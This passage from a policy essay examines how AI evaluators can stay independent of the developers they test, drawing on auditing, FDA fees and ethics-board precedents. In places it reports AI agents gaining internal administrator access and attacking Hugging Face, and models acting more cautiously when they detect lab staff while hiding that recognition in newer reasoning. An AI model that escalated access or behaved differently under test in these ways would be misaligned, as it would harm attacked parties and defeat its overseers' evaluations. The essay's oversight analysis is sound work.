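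Opponents also feared that investors would treat an assigned rating as official and do less checking of their own. GAO's undercover test showed that even an unchecked federal assurance number can have this effect. A public body that assigned AI evaluators would need to say clearly that it had not endorsed their findings.

The third objection was that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to excel. This is true, but issuers had often rewarded high ratings rather than accurate ones, so the loss might have been small. Gujarat's bonus for accuracy shows that a regulator can assign auditors and still reward good work. Rewarding accuracy was easier there because the regulator could find out the true answer within days.

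### Rotation in financial auditing

Rotation interferes less with the client's choice than assignment does. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the lead and reviewing partners to leave a public company's audit after five years, but the audit firm can stay indefinitely. The European Union went further in 2014 by requiring listed companies, banks and insurers to change the firm itself, normally after ten years. Member states can extend that to 20 years if the company puts the work out to tender, or to 24 if it uses two firms jointly.

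The United States has repeatedly declined to require companies to rotate audit firms. Three former SEC chairmen supported the idea before Sarbanes-Oxley, as Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress only ordered a study. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors, raised it again in 2011. Most of the companies and audit firms that responded opposed it, and in July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid such a rule. The Senate never passed the bill, but the board dropped the idea.

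In principle, a time limit helps because an auditor near the end of a term has little future business to lose. The client in the earlier example was worth $10 million in future fees and had a 50 percent chance of leaving after an adverse report. If those fees come to $2 million a year and the auditor must leave after five years, the auditor has $8 million of later fees at stake in the first year, so an honest adverse report costs it $4 million on average. By the third year such a report costs $2 million, which is less than the $3 million expected cost of leniency in that example. In the last year it costs nothing, unless the auditor hopes to sell the client something else or return later.

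The evidence that rotating partners improves audits is weak. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) used the American audit regulator's data on partners. It found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved them. New partners' teams worked longer hours for lower fees, so the audit firms seem to have absorbed much of the cost of getting to know the client. Changing the partner may achieve little because the firm still wants to keep the client, or because audits of large companies already had other safeguards.

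Changing the firm addresses that problem more directly but loses more knowledge. In a 2003 GAO survey, nearly all of the largest audit firms expected a new auditor's first year to cost over 20 percent more than later years, though they had an interest in a high estimate. Italy has required listed companies to rotate audit firms since the 1970s. Cameran and colleagues, in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015), found that the quality of Italian companies' reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change of firm than later. New auditors charged less at first but then more than recovered the discount through higher fees.

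Rotation also works badly when there are few firms to choose from. Vannutelli makes this point about the American rules, although she describes them as requiring a change of audit firm when they require only a change of partner within the firm. A company that must leave one of the four biggest audit firms usually has to pick one of the other three, and it may already buy tax or consulting services from some of them.

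Under Gujarat's old system, plants had to change audit firms at least every three years, and the reports were still false. A plant that chose its next auditor could replace one lenient firm with another. Rotation can even help a client shop for a lenient auditor, because it gives the client a respectable reason to drop a strict one.

### An assignment procedure for AI evaluators

Suppose a law requires an outside test of whether a new AI model can carry out cyberattacks. A public body could assign the evaluator as follows:

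1. **Eligible pool.** The body keeps a separate list for each kind of test. Eight evaluators have shown that they can test for hacking skills.
2. **Conflict check.** Each evaluator declares its income from the developer, its staff's shareholdings, and any pending job offers. The body removes three. The developer can object to others, but the body decides.
3. **Draw.** A computer puts the remaining five in random order. The first one with enough free staff takes the job, and the body records any refusals.
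4. **Terms and fee.** The body sets the questions, the access and a fee that covers the real cost of the work. Developers pay into a common fund, which pays the evaluator the same amount whatever it finds.
5. **Back-check.** In one case out of five, chosen after the report is finished, another evaluator repeats part of the work. The body uses the results when it decides who stays on the list.

A random draw matters most if developers know which evaluators are lenient. If one of the five evaluators is lenient, a developer that could choose would get that one every time, but a draw would assign it one time in five.

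Developers could still try to influence the draw. A developer that dislikes a particular evaluator might offer it a small contract or try to hire one of its staff, so that the conflict check excludes that evaluator. To prevent this, the body could ban evaluators on the list from accepting such contracts, and replace an individual who receives a job offer without excluding the whole organisation.

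A fee that is too low would recreate Gujarat's cheap audits. Evaluators couldn't compete on price, so cutting corners wouldn't win them work, but they might have to do it to break even. The body should therefore base the fee on what thorough tests have cost, including computing, and raise it for models that are harder to test.

The back-check is the hardest step to copy for AI audits. In Gujarat, two people measured the same pollutant with the same equipment. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI test results can differ substantially because of small differences in how, or even when, evaluators run the tests, and that developers sometimes update a model during an evaluation. A back-check would therefore require the developer to keep an unchanged copy of the model, and the first evaluator to keep its instructions and complete test records.

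Even then, disagreement between two evaluators wouldn't prove that the first one was lenient. The second evaluator should begin with the records, which can show whether the report left out a worrying result that the first had seen. It should repeat the tests only if the records don't settle the matter. Paying AI evaluators for agreement, as Gujarat did with its auditors, would be a mistake where nobody knows the right answer, because it would encourage them to guess what the other evaluators would say.

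### Are there enough evaluators?

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on safety evaluation of the most advanced AI. Many of their organisations specialise. Apollo Research, for example, concentrates on deception, and SecureBio on biological risks. The figure of eight eligible evaluators in the example above may therefore be too high. For some tests, only one or two might remain after the conflict check.

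Assignment can still help when so few evaluators qualify. Even if there is only one, a developer that must accept it can't threaten to go elsewhere. But the public body can't easily remove that evaluator for poor work, and nobody else is qualified to back-check it. With two evaluators, each would regularly check the other, and both might become lenient. Duflo and colleagues similarly worried that back-checkers in Gujarat might eventually collude with auditors, but their experiment was too short to find out.

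Rotation is harder in a small field. If only three evaluators can do a certain test and each must leave after two years, each could return four years later. If the developer chose among them, it could still punish a strict evaluator by not inviting it back. Rotating individuals within an evaluator, as American audit firms rotate partners, would also be difficult where only a few people know how to run the test.

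Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works. METR's investigators needed extra visits to OpenAI before they had most of the relevant records for the Hugging Face case. Knowing how a company stores its data and who can answer a question remains useful for years, even though frequent releases soon make knowledge of any one model less valuable. Rotating auditors might therefore help a developer that wanted to hide something, because each new auditor would have to learn how the company works.

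Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in markets where learning about a client is expensive. An AI evaluator could serve for three years. The developer could not dismiss it during that time, and the public body could do so only for bad work. The evaluator would have time to learn about the company, and could report unfavourably in the first year without risking its work for the next two. At the end of the term, the public body would draw a successor, whose work would overlap with the old evaluator's for a few months so that the old evaluator could pass on what it knew.

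Six frontier developers would then need six lead evaluators, who could hire specialists for particular tests. Brundage and colleagues also recommend subcontracting and consortia when no single organisation has all the necessary skills. They think auditors could probably cover most frontier developers at the lower assurance levels by drawing on wider networks of experts, but not yet at the highest level. They don't recommend a particular way to pay for audits because they have seen little evidence on the alternatives.

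A regulator could start gathering that evidence with its first assignments. It could assign evaluators for some kinds of test and let developers choose them for others, then back-check both groups at the same rate. The sample would be too small to give a result as clear as Gujarat's, but the comparison would start to show whether assignment makes a difference when every evaluator expects to be checked.

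## Do public funding and unpaid work make evaluators independent?

An evaluator that takes no money from AI developers has no fee to lose by criticising them. Some non-profit evaluators work this way, and several governments fund their own testing institutes. But most of these evaluators still need a developer's permission to see an unreleased model or internal records, and the developer can refuse it next time.

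### What OpenAI controlled in METR's investigation

METR took no fee for its 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI still had considerable control over it. OpenAI supplied the computing, chose the dates and decided how long the investigators could stay.

To explain the start and end dates, OpenAI said that a model had first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. According to METR, Hugging Face's account and the agents' records supported the end date, but the agreement didn't allow METR to check the start date.

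On 28 July, the day before the agreement, METR published a plan for investigating incidents of this kind. The Decoder reports that METR wanted independent researchers to carry out such investigations, or at least review them. The agreement left out three broader questions from the plan: whether the misbehaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Answering them might have helped the public understand future risk better than reconstructing a single incident would.

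OpenAI gave METR free credits worth about $400,000. These are less worrying than their value suggests, because METR could spend them only on the investigation, but they did tie METR to OpenAI's tools. Stan (2026) points out in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the model METR used for its analysis came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR needed AI help because there were more than a thousand very long records, too many for three people to read in six days, and it warned that the AI analysts were often unreliable.

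METR also needed favours from OpenAI. OpenAI raised the speed at which the investigators could use its model from 40 million to 400 million tokens (small pieces of text) a minute, and switched off cybersecurity filters that had got in the way of the analysis. A $400,000 foundation grant could have paid for the credits, but METR would still have needed OpenAI to agree to raise the limit and switch off the filters.

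OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information from METR's report, so METR opened the report with a short statement that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. The two sides tried to agree on wording to mark each cut. If OpenAI had removed something important and they could not agree on how to describe the gap, METR would have had to say so in the opening statement. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement about what was important, but they know that it looked for such gaps.

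These terms were better than some that METR had accepted before. In October 2025, METR (2025) published a review of OpenAI's experiments on whether a malicious user could retrain the company's open model gpt-oss-120b to be dangerous. METR made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI's guidelines determined which kinds of recommendations were in scope, and a nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval for the published review.

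### Should METR have refused?

Some critics thought METR should have turned down the 2026 terms. They argued that METR could not tell from the records it received how the agents had come to work together, because the explanation might lie outside the agreed dates. In their view, METR should have asked OpenAI to widen the period and publicly withdrawn if OpenAI refused. Otherwise, OpenAI could choose relatively harmless evidence and still benefit from METR's name.

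METR and Redwood Research, whose chief scientist worked on the investigation, gave their reasons in the report they both published. They thought it was valuable to bring in outsiders while OpenAI's own inquiry was still under way. They praised OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand unredacted records and hoped other developers would follow its example. METR also did not want to discourage other developers from volunteering for scrutiny.

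The critics are right that an investigation can be accurate and still miss the most important question. But if METR had refused to take part, the public would probably have had only OpenAI's account. METR's complaints about the first set of records also led OpenAI to provide about four times as many. METR's decision to take part therefore seems reasonable, provided that people don't treat the report as a verdict on OpenAI's overall safety.

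The precedent is more worrying, because if other developers copy these terms, it could become normal for a company to choose the dates and questions for an investigation of its own mistakes. METR can't easily bargain for better terms because only OpenAI can show it OpenAI's internal records. Without that access METR can't investigate OpenAI at all, whereas a paid evaluator that loses a client can look for another.

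In the earlier formula for capture, (*p* − *q*) × *V*, *V* is the value of future work. Working for free removes the fees from *V* but leaves access and the influence and reputation that come with it. If evaluators had a legal right of access, the developer would have to let them in whatever their verdict, so future work would be equally likely after a favourable or an unfavourable one (*p* = *q*). The pressure would then disappear even if *V* were large.

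### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, the heads of several frontier developers said they would welcome "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside the company with much the same access as its employees. Evaluators responded with their own terms in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. It had more than 100 signatories when it appeared, including computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The table compares the letter's conditions with METR's terms at OpenAI in August.

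| | METR at OpenAI, August 2026 | The Forum's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Money | No fee; free credits | No payment that depends on the findings, no other significant business with the developer, and funding that would survive a critical report |
| Access | METR could request records but not search for them itself | The same systems, data and offices as senior employees who do similar risk assessments |
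| Redaction | Any non-public information beyond the broad scope and terms | Only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety |
| Contact with the board | Not among the published terms | Prompt and unfiltered |

The Forum's conditions would be a clear improvement, especially on access, because an evaluator that can search the company's systems doesn't have to guess which records to ask for. The Forum also wants developers to embed several organisations and let them say where they disagree, which would make it harder for one friendly evaluator to shape the overall assessment.

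The exception for intellectual property could weaken the limit on redactions. OpenAI had already cited intellectual property as its reason for allowing METR only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. A developer could claim the exception for almost any technical detail unless somebody outside the company could overrule it. The letter also allows developers to pay evaluators a flat fee, and has no rule about who selects them.

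Many signatories run or work for organisations that could be embedded, so they would benefit from a rule requiring every frontier developer to host evaluators. That doesn't make their conditions wrong, and some of them would lose business under strict conditions. The letter also says embedded evaluation should add to other outside oversight rather than replace it.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published three days later by the research organisation GovAI, explains that working inside the company matters because much of the risk depends on how a developer uses its models internally, which outsiders can't see through a customer's interface. GovAI recommends starting with three subjects: how the developer monitors its AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned, meaning they pursue the goals people intend. It also recommends that the work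 be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear procedure for raising urgent problems.

Long assignments would let evaluators learn how a company works, but could also make them less willing to criticise people they see every day. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar problem with the inspectors it stations at power plants, and normally moves them within seven years. AI evaluators might need to move sooner, because they have much more reason than nuclear inspectors to hope for a job with the company they are examining.

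Some ties between evaluators and developers are personal. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended and that it takes no funding from frontier developers. Nothing suggests that the marriage affected the findings, but a ban on fees doesn't remove personal ties, which are common in a field with only a few hundred specialists. METR's conflict-of-interest policy is to disclose any conflict it can't remove.

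### What California's report recommends

In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of experts to help update the state's AI safety laws. The group's questions included whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to host embedded evaluators, and whether the state should define an adequate audit (Johnson, 2026, *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). By then the Forum's letter had more than 200 signatures.

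The state's Government Operations Agency published its report in November, after consulting the group. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the report's proposals. The state, rather than the companies, would set the baseline standards, and independent testing would be compulsory throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Developers would also have to report more incidents and prepare ways to shut down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency.

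This goes much further than SB 813, which doesn't require any developer to hire an evaluator. Two of the four named experts had already taken positions on the subject. Gillian Hadfield had helped develop the idea of competing private regulators, and Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, had signed the Forum's letter.

Compulsory testing would require developers to have an evaluator, but they might still be able to choose a friendly one. The governor's list of recommendations doesn't specify who would select the evaluators or how they would be paid. Lawmakers could add a rule for assigning evaluators, or public funding, before turning the proposals into law.

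### Can governments do the testing themselves?

A government institute doesn't depend on developers for fees or future contracts, and Parliament or Congress can give it powers that no private evaluator has. The United States, Britain and the European Union have each taken a different approach.

| Public body | Money | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Congress provided up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | Voluntary agreements with developers |
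| UK AI Security Institute | The government gave the original taskforce £100 million in 2023; the institute later advertised about £66 million a year | Voluntary cooperation; it began without legal powers to demand access |
| EU scientific panel | Public money; the panel advises the European Commission and has no laboratory of its own | The Commission can demand access and appoint panel members to evaluate a model |

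The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 the centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, so a developer could leave if it disliked the results. Curi reports that the White House's 2026 framework for AI is also voluntary, and that a White House official thought the companies best understood what the framework required.

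An institute's budget affects how much it can check. METR used $400,000 of computing in six days. At that price, 25 investigations of the same size would have used up the $10 million that Congress provided for the American institute in 2024, leaving nothing for salaries. A public institute with a small budget may also need free credits from the companies it tests.

The British institute has had far more money and can hire more specialists. But it has also relied on developers to share their models, so it has some of the same reasons as METR to keep good relations with them. Public ownership didn't make it especially open about its terms either, as its zero scores in the *Audit Cards* study showed.

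The UK AI Security Institute considers the science "too nascent" for an outside test to certify that a model is safe, although it thinks such tests can encourage developers to improve. Public funding can't quickly make the science mature enough for certification.

The EU has the strongest powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model and access to it, including its source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. A panel of independent experts can alert it to serious risks, and it can appoint panel members or other experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Stan reports that the EU appointed 60 experts in June. The Act requires them to be independent of AI developers.

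An evaluator the Commission appoints doesn't need the developer to invite it back, which is the main protection METR lacked. But the Commission can decide not to use its powers, and sixty part-time advisers can't replace a permanent testing team. In ordinary pre-release evaluations under the EU's code of practice, the developer still chooses the evaluator. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that the code calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice, which leaves developers room to offer less than an evaluator needs.

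### Political pressure, pay and the next job

A public evaluator depends on the government that funds it. In 2025, the American and British institutes both dropped "safety" from their names. The British institute turned away from bias and further towards security and crime. The US Commerce Secretary presented the American change as a break with excessive regulation. Elected governments are entitled to change priorities, but an institute whose mission can change so quickly may avoid findings that would embarrass ministers or slow down an industry they want to promote.

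Governments may also distrust evaluators for reasons that have little to do with the quality of their tests. According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies, and critics have attacked individuals at METR over links to effective altruism, a movement concerned partly with risks from AI. The first complaint raises a real question about independence, but an administration could use either one to exclude evaluators whose conclusions it dislikes.

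Low pay makes these problems worse. The ordinary US civil-service pay scale had a maximum of $195,200 in 2025, and the British institute advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000. Frontier developers can offer several times as much, plus shares. Some people will accept less money for public work, but a testing team can lose much of its expertise if three or four members leave.

Officials who expect to want a job in industry may avoid offending the companies that could hire them. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, joined Anthropic after leaving in 2025. Christiano was the same institute's head of AI safety before joining the OpenAI foundation's board. There is no evidence that either treated a developer leniently while in government. Movement between government and industry doesn't prove capture, and it sometimes brings useful knowledge into government.

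A waiting period between evaluating a company and working for it would reduce that temptation. It would also make public jobs less attractive unless the government paid more, since a specialist who couldn't work for the leading developers for two years would give up a lot of income. Paying people during the waiting period would be cheaper than raising everyone's salary, but might be hard to defend to taxpayers.

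### General taxation or a levy?

Governments could fund evaluators from general taxes or from a levy on developers. A tax-funded institute has no financial tie to developers, but it has to compete with schools and hospitals for money every year, and a government that wants weaker oversight can cut its budget. A levy gives an institute a steadier income and charges the companies that create the risk.

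Even a small levy on developers could greatly expand public testing. If frontier developers had combined annual revenue of $100 billion, a 0.1 percent levy would raise $100 million a year, ten times what Congress provided in 2024. A levy on revenue would be better than a fee for each evaluation, which would give developers a reason to request fewer of them.

A levy doesn't create the same pressure as an ordinary audit fee, as long as developers can't stop paying it or choose another regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, but those companies can't choose their inspectors.

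American banking shows the risk of letting companies choose their regulator. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it oversaw, and had a reputation for being less strict than other regulators. In 2007 Countrywide, one of the country's largest mortgage lenders, changed the legal form of its bank and moved to the office's supervision. Congress voted to abolish the office in 2010, after several of the largest institutions it supervised had failed. Competing national or state AI regulators could create the same problem if each kept the fees from the companies it attracted.

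Several AI proposals include common funding. California's Legislative Analyst's Office describes a proposed ballot measure that would create an AI commission, funded by registration fees and annual charges, to certify independent evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a clearinghouse that would both accredit and fund evaluators. This would free evaluators from developers' money, but it would also give the clearinghouse great power over them. An evaluator that criticised the clearinghouse's methods could lose both its income and its accreditation.

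An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would help start. The fund could begin sooner than a levy because it needs no new law. But if six developers each gave $10 million a year and a harsh report made one of them 30 percentage points more likely to leave, the report would cost the fund an average of $3 million a year. Fixing contributions for five years would reduce this pressure, but the fund's managers would still have to consider the next renewal.

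As with Gujarat's central fund, someone other than the reviewed company would also have to choose the evaluator.

### Did user fees change the FDA's decisions?

For more than thirty years, the companies that the FDA regulates have paid part of its budget. Slow drug reviews had frustrated both companies and patients, and in 1992 Congress allowed the agency to charge drug companies for reviewing their applications. In return, the FDA agreed to meet deadlines. These fees have recently paid for about two-thirds of its human drug programme.

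The fee gives the FDA little reason to approve any particular drug. A company pays whether or not the agency approves its application, and it can't take the drug to another American regulator. A formula sets the total the FDA collects each year, so one more approval doesn't earn the agency more money. The pressure comes from the industry as a whole, because Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with drug companies.

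Reviews became much faster after 1992, partly because the FDA could hire more reviewers. It is harder to tell whether its decisions became worse. GAO reported in 2002 that companies had withdrawn, for safety reasons, 3.1 percent of the new drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 and about 3.5 percent of those approved from 1993 to 2000. Withdrawals are so rare that a difference this small could come from a single drug, and the newer drugs had been on sale for less time. So the figures don't show that the fees made approvals more dangerous, but they don't rule out a modest effect.

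The evidence that the deadlines caused problems is stronger. In a 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to later have serious safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA researchers disputed the data, and the team corrected some of it. In a larger analysis in 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

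Drugs approved just before their deadlines may have been harder to judge, so the deadlines may not explain all of the difference. If the deadlines did cause it, the problem came from the conditions attached to the fees rather than the fees themselves, since the FDA could have accepted tight deadlines in return for tax money too. An AI evaluator that promised to test every new model within two weeks would have the same problem whoever paid it.

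Fees can also influence what a regulator checks. For the first ten years, the FDA could spend these fees on reviewing new drugs but not on monitoring drugs already on the market. A similar rule for an AI levy could lead to many pre-release tests but few investigations of incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, which involved agents OpenAI was testing internally. A law could avoid this by letting the evaluator decide how to divide the money and by keeping developers out of negotiations over the evaluator's goals.

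### Nonprofit boards without investors

Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Stephen Rosenfeld, who had chaired ethics boards, were concerned about private-equity ownership of commercial ethics boards. In 2020, they proposed nonprofit independent boards as an alternative. A nonprofit board could review studies for many institutions, as commercial boards do, but would have no investors seeking to sell it at a profit.

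Making an evaluator a nonprofit would remove one source of pressure, because it could turn down a client or spend more time on a study without disappointing shareholders. It could also use any surplus to train its members or study whether its decisions were good.

But a nonprofit board that charges sponsors still has to attract them. Its managers may want to protect their jobs or expand the organisation, and a sponsor can leave it for a quicker board. Emanuel's argument that profit status is a poor guide to quality applies here too. Start-up grants would help new boards compete with two large companies, but would not make them independent once the grants ran out.

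METR comes closer to what Fernandez Lynch and Rosenfeld wanted, since it is a nonprofit and takes no fees. It still depends on donors, who may have strong views about AI or stop giving, and on the companies that give it access. A levy could replace much of the donated money without turning METR into a government agency. To make METR less dependent on the companies for access, lawmakers would have to give evaluators like it a legal right of access, as the FRONTIER bill would for licensed evaluators, and let someone other than the developer choose which evaluator uses that right.

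## How far does the ethics-board record apply to AI?

Ethics boards and AI evaluators both depend on the organisations they review, but they work in very different markets and their verdicts have different consequences. Some of these differences make AI evaluation less exposed to shopping or capture than paid ethics review, and others make it more exposed.

### Few clients and few evaluators

The main reason to expect stronger capture in AI is that evaluators would depend more on each client. A large commercial ethics board has hundreds of clients, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. An evaluator that worked equally for six of them would get about 17 percent of its income from each, while Western's average corporate or foundation client supplied less than a tenth of one percent. If one client left, the AI evaluator would therefore lose a share of its income more than 160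 times as large.

Evaluators are scarce too. Brundage and colleagues estimated a total of a few hundred full-time staff, counting roughly 21 to 50 people at METR, 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, and more than 100 technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute. The AI Evaluator Forum has grown from eight members in December 2025 to twelve, but one of them, the Center for Democracy and Technology, works on policy rather than testing models.

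Developers also tend to use the same evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November. METR also works inside Anthropic. The terms of OpenAI's agreements fell short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

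The market for third-party AI evaluations is so small that outsiders would probably notice if a developer replaced a well-known evaluator with an obscure one. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* catalogued every evaluation that developers cited in 75 system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 percent were internal, which leaves about two outside evaluations per card. Nobody could compile a similar catalogue of ethics reviews, because sponsors don't have to disclose which boards refused their studies. But developers choose what to mention in a system card, so a catalogue based on the cards would miss an evaluator whose critical report never appeared.

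Evaluators may also think alike. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues warn in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that evaluators share social networks and ideas about risk with developers' staff. Similar views would make shopping less useful, but a developer wouldn't need to shop if every evaluator overlooked the same risk.

The scarcity of evaluators could give them some bargaining power. Illinois enacted its yearly audit requirement in July 2026, so a good evaluator should be able to replace a lost client's fees. But it can't replace its access to that client's unreleased models, which only the client can grant. AI evaluation looks less vulnerable than ethics review to unnoticed switching between reviewers, but more vulnerable to capture.

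### What evaluations cost

Hardly any prices for AI evaluations are public. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the largest figure, reporting that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture will place evaluators inside Anthropic to attack its newest models, test its safeguards and check the models' alignment. Coast valued one ethics review at $1,300. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Accenture deal covers years of work rather than a single evaluation, but they suggest that one AI client can be worth much more than one ethics-review client.

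No evaluator seems to publish the share of its income that comes from each client. METR takes no money from frontier developers, but an evaluator that does charge them could easily get a large share of its income from one client. For example, if a 20-person organisation spends $6 million a year, one $1.5 million contract covers a quarter of its budget.

Accenture looks much safer by this measure. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went on fees, they would be only about 0.3 percent of it. But the people who handle a client's account can depend on that client more than their firm does. According to Brundage and colleagues, Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Together, these fees were well under 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the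 partners who handled the Enron account had much more at stake than the firm did. A limit on client concentration should therefore apply to the team that writes the report as well as to the whole company.

Andersen's consulting work also meant that it audited systems it had helped to design. Accenture's second tie to Anthropic is different, in that it is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture would probably fail the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet.

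### When is a lenient report worth buying?

Most drug trials need an ethics board's approval, so that approval can be worth as much as the trial itself. Developers can ignore most AI evaluations, so they would pay for leniency only if someone else, such as a customer, a court or a government, would act on the report.

A lenient verdict can be worth far more to a developer when the evaluator's verdict is binding. Suppose a new model will earn $500 million a month, so that a three-month delay would cost the developer $1.5 billion. If an unfavourable report would raise the chance of that delay by 2 percentage points, avoiding the report is worth $30 million (0.02 × $1.5 billion). If the law instead blocked the release for three months after every unfavourable report, avoiding one would be worth the full $1.5 billion, or fifty times as much.

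Voluntary evaluation therefore looks safer than ethics review in this respect, but only because it has less power to stop anything. Its power is already growing. Companies that pass verification under Connecticut's pilot can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

Reports could also become valuable for political reasons. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for developers to slow down and have outside evaluators working inside the companies confirm it. A developer that secretly kept up its pace would then have a strong reason to want a friendly evaluator, because its rivals might be slowing down based on that evaluator's findings.

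AI evaluation is also more exposed because its verdicts go out of date quickly. Researchers must tell an ethics board about changes to a study before making them, but AI developers often change a system without giving outside evaluators early access. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. A developer could therefore get an honest favourable report and then release something different.

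### Testing the same model twice

AI evaluations are harder to check than Gujarat's pollution readings but easier to check than an ethics board's judgement. A second evaluator can repeat a test, but the result may differ for reasons other than leniency.

One reason is that the evaluators may not have tested the same version of the model. Brundage and colleagues describe companies substituting a weaker or compressed version when their servers are busy, without telling the evaluator. This is another reason for a developer to keep an unchanged copy of the model for back-checks.

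The second evaluator also needs the same access as the first. An evaluator that can only query a model may miss what another learns from the model's internal workings, its training data or interviews with staff. Even full access might not settle a disagreement. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from its October assessment had several plausible interpretations.

The evaluator's effort matters just as much. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one attempt out of 500. An evaluator that makes 100 attempts has about an 18 percent chance of seeing it, while one that makes 2,000 has about a 98 percent chance. Both could be honest and reach opposite conclusions. A back-check should therefore compare what each evaluator could have found given its computing power and time, which for outside evaluators is often only days or weeks.

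Evaluators don't fully control how much time they get. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes a complaint that evaluators must stay on developers' "good side". The same person blamed this dependence for short testing periods and limited access. A developer could give the first evaluator three weeks and the second three days, which could make the second report look reassuring without influencing anyone's judgement.

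The model may also behave differently under test. Krywko reports that in an experiment, Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at an AI lab. Older models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned that they had recognised the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. A back-checker would need to disguise some of its tests as ordinary use, much as Gujarat's checkers arrived unannounced.

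Developers often won't promise not to train on an evaluator's tests, so if a second evaluator repeats the original questions, the model might do better simply because it was trained on them. The second evaluator should therefore add some new questions of similar difficulty.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest two rules that would make back-checks easier. Under the first, the evaluator would write down its questions, its methods and the evidence it needs before testing, and record any later changes. Under the second, a reserve in a common fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the developer nor the first evaluator could veto. Some of the team work for evaluation organisations, which would benefit from such a fund, but both rules are sensible.

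Back-checks also can't cover what nobody tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo would like to be one of the embedded evaluators it recommends, but the point is sound, because repeating a test of the wrong version of a model only reproduces the misleading result.

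### Grading an audit's independence

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose giving each audit three grades, each from 0 to 3, instead of simply calling it independent. They designed the system for audits of AI agents, including those where another AI does some of the checking.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What technology do the two sides share? | Where does the evidence come from? |
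|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited side reviews itself | The same model and tools | The AI's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, with some shared tools | Logs that the AI's provider controls |
| 2 | An outside organisation that the audited company hires and pays | A different model family, supplier and tools | Signed records that an outside witness can show nobody altered later |
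| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, which has enforceable access | No shared AI components | Records from secure systems that also prevent the provider from inventing them |

The lowest of the three grades becomes the overall grade, so even a government-appointed auditor would get 0 if it used the developer's model to read the developer's unverified account. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident could get at most 1 because it relied on records that OpenAI controlled. Coast's review of the gel would also have scored badly on evidence, since the board took the company's word that the FDA had cleared the gel.

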